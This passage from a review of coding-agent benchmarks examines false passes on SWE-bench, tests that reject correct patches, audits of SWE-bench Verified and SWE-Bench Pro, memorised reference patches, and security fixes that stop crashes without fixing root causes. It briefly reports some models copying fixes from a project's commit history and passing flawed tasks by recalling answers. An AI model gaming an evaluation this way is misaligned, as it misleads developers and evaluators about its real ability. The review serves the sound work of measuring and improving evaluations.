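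If the sample's rate of 28.6% holds for all 260 divergent patches, about 74 of them are wrong. Another 23 patches failed the wider tests without PatchDiff flagging them, which brings the total to about 97, or 11% of the 877. The three tools made 1,500 attempts in total, so 97 false passes add about six points to the average resolve rate. The published abstract gives 6.2 points.

A sample of 77 is consistent with an inflation of anywhere from about 5 to 8 points. The 51 undecided patches add more uncertainty. The estimate in effect treats them all as correct, and if they were all wrong, about 31% of the plausible patches would be false passes and the inflation would be 18 points. PatchDiff also can't find every difference, so some of the patches it didn't flag may be wrong too. The 6.2 points are best read as a cautious estimate for single attempts. An agent with several attempts has more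 chances to produce a false pass.

Half of the 22 wrong patches were regressions like the SymPy one, which fixed the reported problem but broke something else. Six were partial fixes. In scikit-learn-14496, for example, a setting for a clustering method was meant to accept fractions between 0 and 1, but they caused an error. The agent corrected only some of the faulty code, so certain fractions still failed. Three patches made an unnecessary, harmful change, and two contained plain coding errors. One of these catches an exception by a name that the file never defines, and it passed because no test reached that line.

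Location scores would probably not have caught many of these errors. In 36 of the 77 sampled patches, the agent and the developer made the same change in different ways. Another 21 differed because the agent did something extra, and only 4 because it left something out, which low recall would reveal. The remaining 16 had no change in common with the reference, so a location score would be more likely to catch errors there. These counts include patches that may be correct, so they are better evidence of where behaviour diverges than of where errors come from.

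### Adding tests to the benchmark

Another way to deal with false passes is to improve the benchmark's tests so that they reject similar patches in future. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to choose the files, functions and lines where new tests belonged and then to write them. If an agent's patch and the reference patch gave different results, two of the researchers checked whether the original tests had been too weak.

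The main example is a function in the plotting library seaborn that fits a curve through data. It was supposed to ignore missing values, but the original test only covered rows where both x and y were missing. The agent's patch deletes missing values from x and y separately. If a row is missing only its x value, the two lists end up with different lengths and the function stops with an error. The reference patch removes every row in which either value is missing.

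The reference patch edits `__call__` and the agent edited `_fit_predict`, so the agent's wrong patch scores zero on function-level location. But removing the incomplete rows inside `_fit_predict` would also have worked, so the location of the edit did not make the patch wrong.

On SWE-bench Verified, the new tests rejected 92 patches across 26 tasks. Yu, Zhu and colleagues also found that the program for reading test logs could mistake a comment for a test name when an entry ran over two lines. Fixing this changed the recorded tests for 271 of the 500 tasks and exposed 79 patches that should have failed. Together, the new tests and the fixed program removed 169 passes from SWE-bench Verified and 176 from SWE-bench Lite. Nearly half of the passes removed from Verified involved existing tests that the benchmark had misread.

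The changes moved 11 of 45 entries on the Verified leaderboard and 18 of 44 on Lite. At the top of Verified, Amazon's agent fell from 55.0% to 53.6% and tied with devlo, which had been at 54.2%. These corrections are small, and the method could only be applied to tasks that at least one agent had already passed.

### Writing wrong patches on purpose

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, found far more false passes with a more aggressive method. It has two stages, both using GPT-5.

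The first stage aims to test code that the original tests never run. GPT-5 writes additional tests based on the issue, the reference patch and the original tests. It then reviews them and loosens any that depend on details of the reference patch, such as the exact wording of an error message. Next, a program traces which lines in the same function or class affect the changed lines or depend on them. If the tests miss any of these lines, GPT-5 adds tests that run them.

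A test can run a line of code without detecting a mistake in it, so in the second stage GPT-5 writes wrong patches that pass the original tests. One is for astropy, an astronomy library that reads data files in which the word "NO" marks a missing value. According to the issue, any mix of upper and lower case should work. The deliberately wrong patch accepts "NO" and "no" but not "No", and it passes because the original tests don't include "No".

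Three language models vote on whether each such patch is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves differently from the reference. If a wrong patch passes the tests, GPT-5 writes a test to reject it. If the models vote that a patch is equivalent to the reference but the tests reject it, GPT-5 loosens the tests. The vote matched human labels on equivalence for 98 of 100 patches.

Yu, Cao and colleagues applied the new tests to 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025. The tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%), and 251 of the 500 tasks had at least one rejected patch. Resolve rates fell by 14.6 points on average. Most of this drop came from simply asking GPT-5 for more tests, as its initial tests alone lowered the rates by 10.3 points. Using the traced lines increased the drop to 11.3 points, and using the wrong patches accounted for the rest.

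| Agent | Original score | Score with the new tests | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 62.2% | 1 | 5 |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 65.4% | 2 | 1 |
| TRAE (June 2025 version) | 75.2% | 58.0% | 7 | 18 |
| Sonar Foundation Agent with Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 75.0% | 64.2% | 8 | 2 |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 71.8% | 61.2% | 20 | 11 |

All 30 agents changed rank, but their original scores were within 8.4 points of each other, so a difference of a few tasks could move an agent several places. Yu, Cao and colleagues also retested 29 models that worked only through a command line and had originally scored between 8% and 74%. No model moved more than three places, and the rank correlation between the old and new lists is about 0.99. Weak tests therefore seem to make comparisons between close scores unreliable while leaving the broad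 order of models intact.

Two of the researchers sorted 100 of the rejected patches by type of error. They attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. The rest had mismatched data types (7), mishandled boundary cases (6), an off-by-one index (1), or other errors (4).

A patch can be wrong because of a small logic error, as in one agent's fix to Django's administration site. The "Save as new" button copies a record, so it should appear for users who have permission to add records, but the old code checked for permission to change them. The reference patch checks for add permission instead, while the agent's patch requires both. The agent's patch edits the right condition, yet it still hides the button from users who can add records but not change them. The original tests didn't include such a user, so the patch passed.

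One SymPy task required arithmetic on a customised type of permutation to return the same type. The agent updated the main constructor but not the internal function that other operations use to create permutations, so some results still had the wrong type. This is partly a localisation failure, and function-level recall could have helped detect it.

There is no sign that false passes are rarer on SWE-bench Pro, which is harder than SWE-bench Verified. On 150 Pro tasks, the new tests rejected at least one patch for 97 and lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points. The comparison with all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified is somewhat uneven, because the researchers chose only Pro tasks that some agent had passed.

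The measured drop also depends on which model writes the tests. On the same 50 tasks, tests written by GPT-5 lowered the average score by 19.4 points, while tests written by GLM-4.7, an open model, lowered it by 15.9. Both sets of tests rejected patches on 31 tasks.

### New tests that copy the reference

Any added test may check for a detail of the reference patch that the issue did not require. Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found this fault in 53 of them, even though GPT-5 had been told to avoid it.

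In one example, the testing tool pytest crashed when it tried to display a certain kind of binary data. The reference patch displays the data safely and cuts the text off at 42 characters. GPT-5 wrote a test that enforced this limit. A patch that fixed the crash but displayed 50 characters would have failed the test, even though the issue doesn't mention length.

The researchers corrected the tests for these 53 tasks, and their headline figures use the corrected versions. Leaving the tasks out reduces the number of rejected patches from 2,184 to 1,683 and the average drop from 14.6 to 11.2 points. The 53 tasks are 11% of the benchmark but account for 23% of the rejections, even after the corrections. These issues may be vague, so that agents get them wrong more often, or some of the corrected tests may still require too much.

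Yu, Cao and colleagues describe the 53 tasks as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but that figure is the share of tasks with at least one faulty test. They don't report the share of correct patches that the tests reject, which would be more useful for judging the headline result.

The paper's opening example is a request for Django to pass a PostgreSQL password to another program through an environment variable, which has to be text. The reference patch converts the password to text first. A new test uses a whole number as the password, and 25 patches fail it because they don't convert it. Passwords are nearly always text already, and the paper's summary of the request doesn't mention numbers. A reviewer might well prefer the reference patch, but calling the other 25 wrong seems harsh.

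Wang and colleagues might have left such a patch undecided. This difference probably explains part of the gap between their estimate of 11% and the 20% in *SWE-ABS*, although the two studies also examined different agents. The 20% is well below the 31% that Wang and colleagues would have reached by counting all their undecided patches as wrong. It seems reasonable to conclude from both studies that between a tenth and a fifth of the tasks resolved by agents of 2024 and 2025 were false passes.

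All three methods use the reference patch as the standard for correct behaviour, so they inherit its faults. A test that required SymPy to print an empty tuple as `(,)` would reject the better patch. Human review can catch such a test before it enters the benchmark. Audits of the original SWE-bench tests have found that developers' own tests can also reject correct patches.

### Passing after a poor process

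*AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examines how agents arrive at passing patches. It is concerned with "lucky passes", in which an agent repeats failed edits, skips testing or works in a disordered way but still produces a passing patch. The researchers collected OpenHands runs by eight models on SWE-bench Verified and analysed 1,815 runs on 47 tasks. Of those runs, 1,136 had passed.

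A program labels each action as exploring, editing, checking or bookkeeping. The label depends on earlier actions, so reading a file counts as exploring at first but as checking once the agent has edited that file. The program then merges at least five passing runs on the same task into a branching graph, where runs that begin with equivalent actions share a path until they diverge. It scores each run from 0 to 100 by comparing it with a graph built from other runs.

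The score depends mostly on how closely the run matches the graph, but a quarter of it is a measure of coherence:

coherence = forward moves / (forward moves + backtracks) × (1 − blind retries / all transitions)

Going from reading code to editing it is a forward move, and going from testing back to reading is a backtrack. A run with 6 forward moves, 2 backtracks and 1 blind retry among 10 transitions has a coherence of 6/8 × 0.9 = 0.675.

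Sahoo and colleagues call a passing run lucky if its total score is below 47. By this rule, 122 runs (10.7%) were lucky. Sahoo and colleagues also used a program to sort these runs into five categories.

| Category | Lucky passes |
|---|---|
| Repeated, poorly organised attempts | 42 |
| Incomplete implementation | 41 |
| Short run without any checking | 19 |
| Valid but unusual approach | 15 |
| Very long, unfocused exploration | 5 |

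The 10.7% is close to the 11% that Wang and colleagues estimated for wrong patches, but the two figures measure different things. A patch that took 20 clumsy attempts may be entirely correct. Only the incomplete implementations, 3.6% of the passing runs, are supposed to have passed because the tests were too weak. Even these are identified by signs such as low coverage of the steps in other successful runs, not by finding an input on which the patch fails, so a small but sufficient fix could receive the same label.

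The cutoff of 47 is also somewhat arbitrary. Sahoo and colleagues took it from a pilot experiment in which 46.4 best separated passing runs from failing ones, but the pilot scored runs with a different formula and different weights. They also count the 15 valid but unusual approaches as lucky. Without these, the rate would be 9.4%.

Lucky runs made up 0.5% of Claude Opus 4.5's passing runs, 18.7% of Opus 4.6's and 23.2% of GPT-4.1's. Opus 4.6 had an unusually large number of short runs in which it did no checking. That is a concern if someone plans to use its patches without reviewing them, but a strong model that sees a simple fix and makes it immediately hasn't necessarily been lucky.

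A good process doesn't guarantee a correct patch either. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that a run with a high score may still produce an incorrect or insecure patch if the tests are incomplete. An agent could read the right SymPy file, add `if evaluate:` to the right check, run the tests once and submit, and its trajectory would look orderly.

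## Audits of tests that reject correct patches, and of memorised tasks

Tests can also fail a patch that fixes the issue. Django's `SelectDateWidget`, a form element for choosing a date, used to crash with an overflow error when a request contained an extremely large year, month or day. The only change requested in the issue is to stop the crash. The reference patch makes the widget return the text "0-0-0" for such a date, and the tests require exactly that text. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, point out that the widget already returns the submitted values for other invalid dates, so a developer could reasonably do the same here. That patch would stop the crash but fail the tests. None of the fifteen attempts at this task covered in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) resolved it.

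Hidden tests can be fair. *Relic* (2026), a paper on teams of AI agents, distinguishes hidden test inputs from hidden requirements. If the task is to write a program that supports the JSON and CSV data formats, a test can fairly use a JSON file that the agent has never seen. But a test that also requires support for YAML adds a requirement the agent could not have known about.

### How false rejections distort the scores

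Suppose an agent fixes the date widget by returning the submitted values, and edits the same function as the reference patch. Its function-level precision and recall are both 1, but its patch fails the tests. From these scores alone, the agent seems to have found the right code and written a bad patch. Kim and colleagues' method would count the run as an edit-quality failure, although the fault lies in the test. False rejections therefore make patch writing look like a bigger obstacle than it is. The effect is probably largest for agents that are good at localisation, because more of their rejected patches are in the right place.

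A correct patch that the tests reject can also look as if it was made in the wrong place. In django-13794, the `add` template filter returned an empty string when it tried to join an ordinary string to a lazy string, which Django computes only when it needs the value. A fix inside the filter would do everything the issue asks. But one of the tests adds two lazy integers with `+`, which works only if the patch changes Django's lazy objects themselves, so a fix inside the filter fails the tests and probably gets a low location score as well.

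### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, although three developers had screened each task for unfair tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: the tests still reject correct patches, and models have seen some of the answers in training.

OpenAI audited the 138 benchmark tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

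| Flaw | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which require a particular implementation | 49 | 35.5% |
| Wide tests, which check for behaviour the task doesn't mention | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other flaws | 7 | 5.1% |
| All flawed tasks | 82 | 59.4% |

OpenAI concludes that 59.4% of the tasks have tests that reject correct submissions. Its breakdown supports only 54.3%, the combined share for narrow and wide tests, because OpenAI doesn't explain what the other flaws were.

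Pylint-4551 is an example of a task with narrow tests. The task is to make pyreverse, Pylint's tool for drawing class diagrams, read Python's type hints, so that a parameter written as `a: str = None` appears in the diagram as `a : String`. The developer's solution added a helper function, `get_annotation`, which the test file imports by name. A patch that does the same job without a function of that name causes an import error before any test in the file runs. Jimenez and colleagues designed a filter to remove tasks that depend on names an agent couldn't guess, but it evidently missed this one.

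The tests in sympy-18199 are too wide for a different reason. SymPy's `nthroot_mod` function finds numbers x that satisfy xⁿ = a mod p, which means that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. If a is a multiple of p, then 0 is a solution, but the function failed to return it. The developer's pull request fixed this bug and two others, but the task description covers only the missing zero. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. The reference patch contains all three fixes, so an agent that did only what the task asked could also have lower localisation recall.

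The audit covered only tasks that o3 had trouble with, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the 500. The true share could be higher, because the audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks. O3 consistently passed those, but their tests might still reject other correct patches.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers move to Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro. Its public set has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The benchmark's designers tried to prevent false rejections by having people add missing context to the issues and by giving the agent a list of requirements and a description of the interface (the names and inputs that other code relies on).

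Five months later OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how it had checked the public set:

1. An automated filter read each task's instructions, tests and past attempts by models, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.
2. AI agents based on Codex investigated each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which helped them decide whether a developer could have inferred a missing detail. A researcher then made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set.
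3. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed a judgement before they saw the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI combines the results into an estimate of about 30% and sorts the flaws into four kinds. Overly strict tests are what the earlier audit called narrow tests, and underspecified prompts replace its category of wide tests. Misleading prompts point the agent towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests. Low-coverage tests check too little, so wrong patches can pass.

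The 30% therefore includes flaws other than false rejections. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers' most common label was low coverage, and the agent-assisted review gave that label to 4.1%. Subtracting these tasks leaves about 25% for the engineers and 23% for the agent-assisted review, so the two reviews give similar estimates of how many tasks could penalise a correct patch. The subtraction is rough because the engineers often gave a task several labels, and OpenAI doesn't report separate shares for the other three flaws.

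In one of the broken tasks, the agent has to write entries from a table of contents as Markdown. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* identifies the project as OpenLibrary. The instructions specify the spacing character by character and show an example that begins with one space, but the hidden test expects two. An agent that followed the instructions exactly would edit the right function and still fail.

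Neither review included tasks that the filter had passed, so the audit can't show how many flaws the filter missed. It also can't show how often the reviewers would have called an ordinary task broken, which matters because people who see only suspicious tasks may be quicker to find fault.

### How many failed patches were correct?

An audit of tasks shows where false rejections can happen, but not how often they happen to agents' patches. Aggarwal and Hu estimated both. They gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the task description and the tests, but not the reference patch. They asked each model to imagine competent developers fixing the issue without having seen the tests, and to judge whether every reasonable fix would pass. Each model then scored the task from 1 (the tests check what the description states) to 4 (the tests check how someone wrote the fix). A task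 counts as overspecified if both models score it 3 or higher.

The method mostly agreed with people's earlier judgements of the tests. It flagged 65 of 67 tasks that OpenAI had excluded from SWE-bench Verified because all three reviewers thought the tests might reject valid fixes. It also flagged 35 of 45 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that other researchers had repaired for the same reason, and only 4 of 94 tasks known to be fine. Those 94 tasks were easy, since at least 90% of the leading agents had resolved each one, so false alarms could be more common on harder tasks.

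Across the full benchmarks, the two models flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 in SWE-Bench Pro (35%) as having suspect tests. The 30 highest-scoring agents on Verified resolved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. At those rates, an agent would fail about 81 flagged tasks and 46 others, so nearly two thirds of its failures would be on flagged tasks.

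Hard tasks may also have more demanding tests, so a low resolve rate doesn't prove that the failed patches were correct. Aggarwal and Hu therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the flagged requirements and regraded 2,186 failed patches. With the looser tests, 61% passed. This would add 33 to 60 tasks to each agent's total, or about 44 on average, roughly a third of its failures.

That is probably too high an estimate of false rejections, because a looser test can also let wrong patches through. As a control, the researchers forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches on those tasks then passed. When the model was not forced to loosen those tests, it left them unchanged. Jiang and colleagues read failed patches by hand and judged 16.5% of them correct. The two studies used different agents and tasks, but together they suggest that between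 a sixth and a third of the failures of strong agents on SWE-bench Verified are false rejections.

Small corrections can change the order of agents with nearly equal scores. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) compared adjacent entries in the SWE-bench Verified top 30. The median gap was one task, and none of the 29 gaps was statistically significant. The corrections that Aggarwal and Hu propose differ by as much as 27 tasks between agents, so they could easily reorder this group.

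When a test fails because a name is missing, the agent is sometimes at fault. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend a program in stages, recorded 228 stages where the agent's code prevented the hidden tests from compiling. Mismatched interfaces caused 61% of these failures. But the agent had been given about three quarters of the missing names and hadn't used them; 44% appeared in the instructions for the current stage and another 31% in those for an earlier stage. Auditors therefore need to check the task description before calling an import error a false rejection.

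Telling the agent which names the tests need makes the tests fairer, but *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) warns that such hints can give away part of the solution. The paper evaluates ways to disclose the interface without explaining how to implement it. A hint that names a file or function also acts as a partial location oracle, so the localisation score measures less of the agent's own search.

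### A lower estimate

In June 2025, Brand and Denain reached a much more favourable estimate for SWE-bench Verified, with 5–10% of its tasks invalid. They found 85 tasks that none of the five highest-ranked agents at the time had solved, reviewed 40 of them by hand, and judged 14 (35%) invalid. If that rate holds for all 85, about 6% of the benchmark is invalid, or 10% if it also holds for tasks that only one or two of the agents had solved.

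Brand and Denain also tried to be strict. In one task, the issue mentions an error with negative hours, while the tests also check negative minutes. They counted the task as invalid, although many developers would expect a fix to cover both.

| Audit | Benchmark | Tasks examined | Judged flawed | Share of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain | Verified | 40 that five leading agents failed | 14 | 5–10% (extrapolated) |
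| OpenAI, February 2026 | Verified | 138 that o3 did not consistently solve | 82 | At least 16% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Verified | All 500 | 117 | 23% |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Pro | 286 that a filter flagged | 200 or 249 | 27% or 34% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Pro | All 731 | 258 | 35% |

Sampling error doesn't seem to explain the difference between the two manual audits of Verified. Brand and Denain found 14 of 40 tasks invalid, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 50%, below OpenAI's 59%. Their sample should also have contained more invalid tasks, since it included only tasks that all five agents had failed. The reviewers most likely had different standards for what a developer should infer from an issue.

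OpenAI's figure looks more reliable because at least six engineers reviewed each task and a second team checked their findings, whereas Brand and Denain assumed that tasks solved by three or more agents were valid. Their organisation, Epoch AI, seems to have become more cautious. Its *SWE-bench Verified* still gives the 5–10% estimate but now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

### Memorised patches

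A model can pass an unfair test if it remembers the answer. OpenAI noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the audit had identified as almost impossible. One was django-14725, whose tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. A model that hadn't seen Django's later releases could write an equally good patch and fail. Tests with unstated requirements therefore favour models that have memorised more from exposure to the benchmark.

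To look for memorisation more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task. GPT-5 had the reference patch and up to 15 turns to draw out details. Another model judged how much task-specific information the answers contained, and OpenAI also checked whether GPT-5's questions had revealed too much.

All three models reproduced a reference patch or details of one. GPT-5.2 received the task ID django-11451 and a fragment of the task's description, about a database query that Django makes even when the username is `None`. It named the file and the function and produced the exact condition from the reference patch, including a check for a missing password that the fragment didn't mention. Given only the ID of another Django task, Gemini reproduced the task's description and fix, with the correct line numbers.

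Memorisation inflates both localisation accuracy and patch correctness, because a model that remembers the patch also remembers where it goes. OpenAI's examples show that memorisation happens, but we can't tell how common it is because OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks produced strong evidence of it. The questions also encouraged recall, whereas an agent working normally might never use what it remembers.

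In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much memorisation raises scores. Model developers rarely publish their training data, so Wu and colleagues inferred its contents in two stages.

They first test whether a model has seen a repository. They select pieces of code that occur repeatedly in it, each containing a word that is rare elsewhere and hard to guess from the context. The model receives the beginning of a piece and scores a hit if any of its completions contains the exact word. If the chance of a lucky hit is P₀, the probability of at least k hits in n attempts without having seen the repository is

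p = Σ C(n, i) · P₀ⁱ · (1 − P₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

With P₀ = 0.1, for example, 4 hits in 10 attempts give p = 0.013, which is fairly strong evidence that the model has seen the repository. The attempts aren't fully independent, because code within a project is often repetitive. The researchers remove near-duplicates to reduce this problem.

The second stage checks whether the reference fix was still in the project when the model's training data ended. Model developers usually train on recent copies of a repository, so a fix that had survived until then was probably in the data. On three open models with known training data, the method separated seen from unseen tasks with a score of about 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

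When Wu and colleagues removed the tasks that models had probably seen, the resolve rates of the top ten entries on medium-difficulty tasks fell by more than 20% in relative terms, so a rate of 50% would drop below 40%. The effect shrank from 40% in 2023 to 5% in 2025, which they attribute to newer models being better at unfamiliar problems.

SWE-bench Verified has only about 40 "medium" tasks, defined as those that take an engineer one to four hours. Wu and colleagues found that more than half of the reference fixes in the benchmarks they studied had survived, so filtering out those tasks left perhaps 20 or fewer medium ones. The remaining tasks involve code that developers later rewrote, so they may also differ from the removed tasks in other ways. The result is good evidence that older scores were inflated, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

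### Memorised locations

Memory may help models even more with finding the faulty code. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) tested whether models could name the file that contained a bug from the issue text alone. The highest accuracy was 76% on SWE-bench tasks and 53% on tasks from repositories outside the benchmark.

The 53% shows that a model can often guess a file without remembering the task, since an issue may mention a class or module whose location follows from the project's naming habits. The 23-point difference roughly indicates how much familiarity adds, though it could also reflect clearer issues or more predictable file names in the SWE-bench projects. Either way, a high file-level localisation score on these projects is weak evidence that an agent can search an unfamiliar repository.

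The experiments in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, in which agents did worse when familiar repositories looked different, are a more direct test. The researchers made four kinds of change:

- They reworded the issue.
- They renamed files, modules, classes and functions, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. A program translated the agent's commands back to the real names.
- They reordered the functions and classes within the files that the reference patch edits.
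- They rewrote the code near the bug in another form that behaved the same way, and ran the tests to confirm that the bug was still there.

The table shows the share of tasks resolved and the average number of actions per task.

| Model | Original | New names only | All four changes | Actions, original | Actions, all four changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% | 20 | 33 |
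| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% | 11 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% | 46 | 100 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | not tested | 42.3% | 51 | 92 |

Changing the names accounted for most of the drop in resolve rates, while rewording the issue made almost no difference. Gemini's resolve rate fell furthest, but the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorisation.

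In django-11999, Django overwrote a display method that the user had defined. With the original names, the agent searched for a familiar pattern, found the right file at once and finished in 37 actions. With the new names, it took 217 actions, mostly listing files and reading code, and then submitted the same patch. Both runs have the same location score and test result, so the extra searching is visible only in the trajectories.

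The new names might simply be worse. `QuerySet` describes a set of database queries and `LedgerSuite` doesn't, so a developer who had never used Django would also find the renamed code harder to follow. The researchers checked this by testing GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks created after the model's release. It resolved 17.3% of them both with and without the changes.

That result is weaker than it looks, because 17.3% is only 19 tasks. A proportional fall as large as the one on SWE-bench Verified would have meant losing four or five of them, a difference that could easily be obscured by chance. The number of actions is better evidence, as it rose by only 8% on the new tasks, compared with 76% on SWE-bench Verified. If poor names were the main problem, the number of actions should have risen sharply on the new tasks too. Familiarity with the benchmark's repositories therefore probably makes localisation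 easier than it would be in a private codebase.

### Current scores and audit trails

The best published score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9% when OpenAI stopped using the benchmark. By June 2026, the top score was about 90% on LLM Stats' *SWE-Bench Verified*, a page that collects scores for 99 models. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the best score on the public set of SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

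These scores are hard to reconcile with the audits unless models are passing some of the flawed tasks. If all 82 flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. A model that scores 90% must have passed at least 32 of them. On SWE-Bench Pro, the limit would be about 75–77%, and the leading score exceeds that too. The models may have remembered or guessed the hidden details, or the reviewers may have wrongly judged some tasks unsolvable. The total score isn't enough to tell which of these happened.

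SWE-Bench Pro has problems with leaked answers too. In February, OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of memorisation there than in Verified, and no model reproduced a complete reference patch. But The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June because some models had copied the fix from the project's commit history. Epoch AI prevents this in its own tests of SWE-bench Verified by deleting all history after the date of the issue.

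Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every published leaderboard should include an audit trail. The trail would cover the human review of the benchmark and what was removed, any unstated details the tests require, the steps taken against leaks, and the remaining uncertainty. The leaderboard would also show a separate score for a cleaner subset of the benchmark, if there is one. Ganhotra wants the same rules for companies' internal benchmarks, such as "Expert-SWE", on which OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 without disclosing what the test contains.

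Labels for individual tasks would be especially useful for separating localisation from patch writing. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI published the results of its audits but not the task labels. Without them, other researchers can't remove the tasks OpenAI judged broken and recalculate how many failures come from bad patches. However, if the hidden requirements were published, they could end up in the training data of future models.

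Aggarwal and Hu have released their data, so leaderboards could already add a second score for SWE-bench Verified. The top 30 agents average about 75% on all 500 tasks and 88% on the 383 that the two judges didn't flag. Removing unfair tests accounts for only part of that difference, because the flagged tasks also tend to be harder, and leaving them out would raise the score even if some of the flags were wrong.

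## Security patches that stop the crash and leave the bug

Benchmarks for vulnerability repair often use a weaker test than SWE-bench does. A security report usually comes with a proof of concept, an input that makes the program crash. The grader applies the agent's patch, runs the program on this input, and accepts the patch if the program no longer crashes. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) surveys 13 benchmarks and datasets, three of which rely on crash inputs alone. Others also run the project's existing tests.

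### Crash site and root cause

Suppose an image viewer has a function, `alloc_row`, that reserves 3 bytes for each pixel in a row, but pixels in transparent images need 4 bytes. When another function, `copy_row`, writes a transparent row of 100 pixels, it puts 400 bytes into a 300-byte buffer and the program crashes.

An agent could add a length check to `copy_row` that skips any row too long for the buffer. The program would no longer crash on the test input, so the patch would pass. But `alloc_row` would still compute the wrong length. Transparent images would lose their rows, and any other function that writes to the buffer could still overflow it. The proper fix is to reserve 4 bytes per pixel in `alloc_row`.

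Either function could count as the right location, because the crash occurs in `copy_row` but the root cause is in `alloc_row`. If the reference patch corrects `alloc_row`, the agent's patch has a function-level recall of 0, which is a useful warning. But if the project's developer also only added a check to `copy_row`, the agent's patch has a recall of 1 and a proper fix to `alloc_row` has a recall of 0.

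Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026) warn in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* that developers sometimes fix only the symptom. Developers can also write an inadequate check in a sensible place. *P2Patch* (2026) gives the example of a 2016 patch to the Java library plexus-utils. The patch was meant to keep files inside a certain directory, but a path to a neighbouring directory could get past the check, so a later patch had to correct it.

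Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, measured agents' tendency to patch near the crash site. They ran Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol on the 300 C and C++ tasks of SEC-bench, an older benchmark that tests patches only against the crash input. The agent received a crash report listing the crash stack, the chain of function calls in progress when the program failed. It passed 97.3% of the tasks, and 81% of its patches edited a function on that stack.

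In 92 of the tasks, the developer's fix was outside the crash stack, but 64% of the agent's patches for these tasks edited functions on the stack. The implied share for the other tasks is about 88%, so the agent did edit code outside the stack more often when the cause was elsewhere, but not often enough. An edit on the stack isn't necessarily wrong, but in these 92 tasks it is a reason for suspicion.

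One task concerns mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. Its compiler translates a program into instructions that a virtual machine runs. When a function call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler should pack them into an array. Because of a wrong constant, it sometimes left 15 arguments unpacked. The virtual machine then read an ordinary value as if it were an array and crashed.

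The developer corrected the condition in the compiler. The agent instead made the virtual machine check that the value was an array. This stopped the reported crash, but other routines that read arguments had no such check and could still crash. And if the first argument was an array, the virtual machine would treat it as the whole list of arguments and return a wrong result without any error.

### Related crashes and ordinary inputs

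Shen and colleagues then built PatchBench, a set of 213 tasks whose fixes all lie outside the crash stack. They moved old vulnerabilities into newer versions of the same projects and rewrote the surrounding code so that agents could not just repeat a memorised patch. They also edited the reference patches by hand and dropped tasks where the developer had missed the root cause.

To test the patches, they used fuzzers, tools that generate many variations of an input. A patch solves a task only if it meets three conditions:

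- The program survives all the generated inputs that used to trigger the same crash.
- On harmless inputs, the program has no memory errors and gives the same output as with the reference patch.
- The project's unit tests still pass, apart from any that fail with the reference patch.

| Agent | Stops the original crash | Stops related crashes too | Solves the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
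| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
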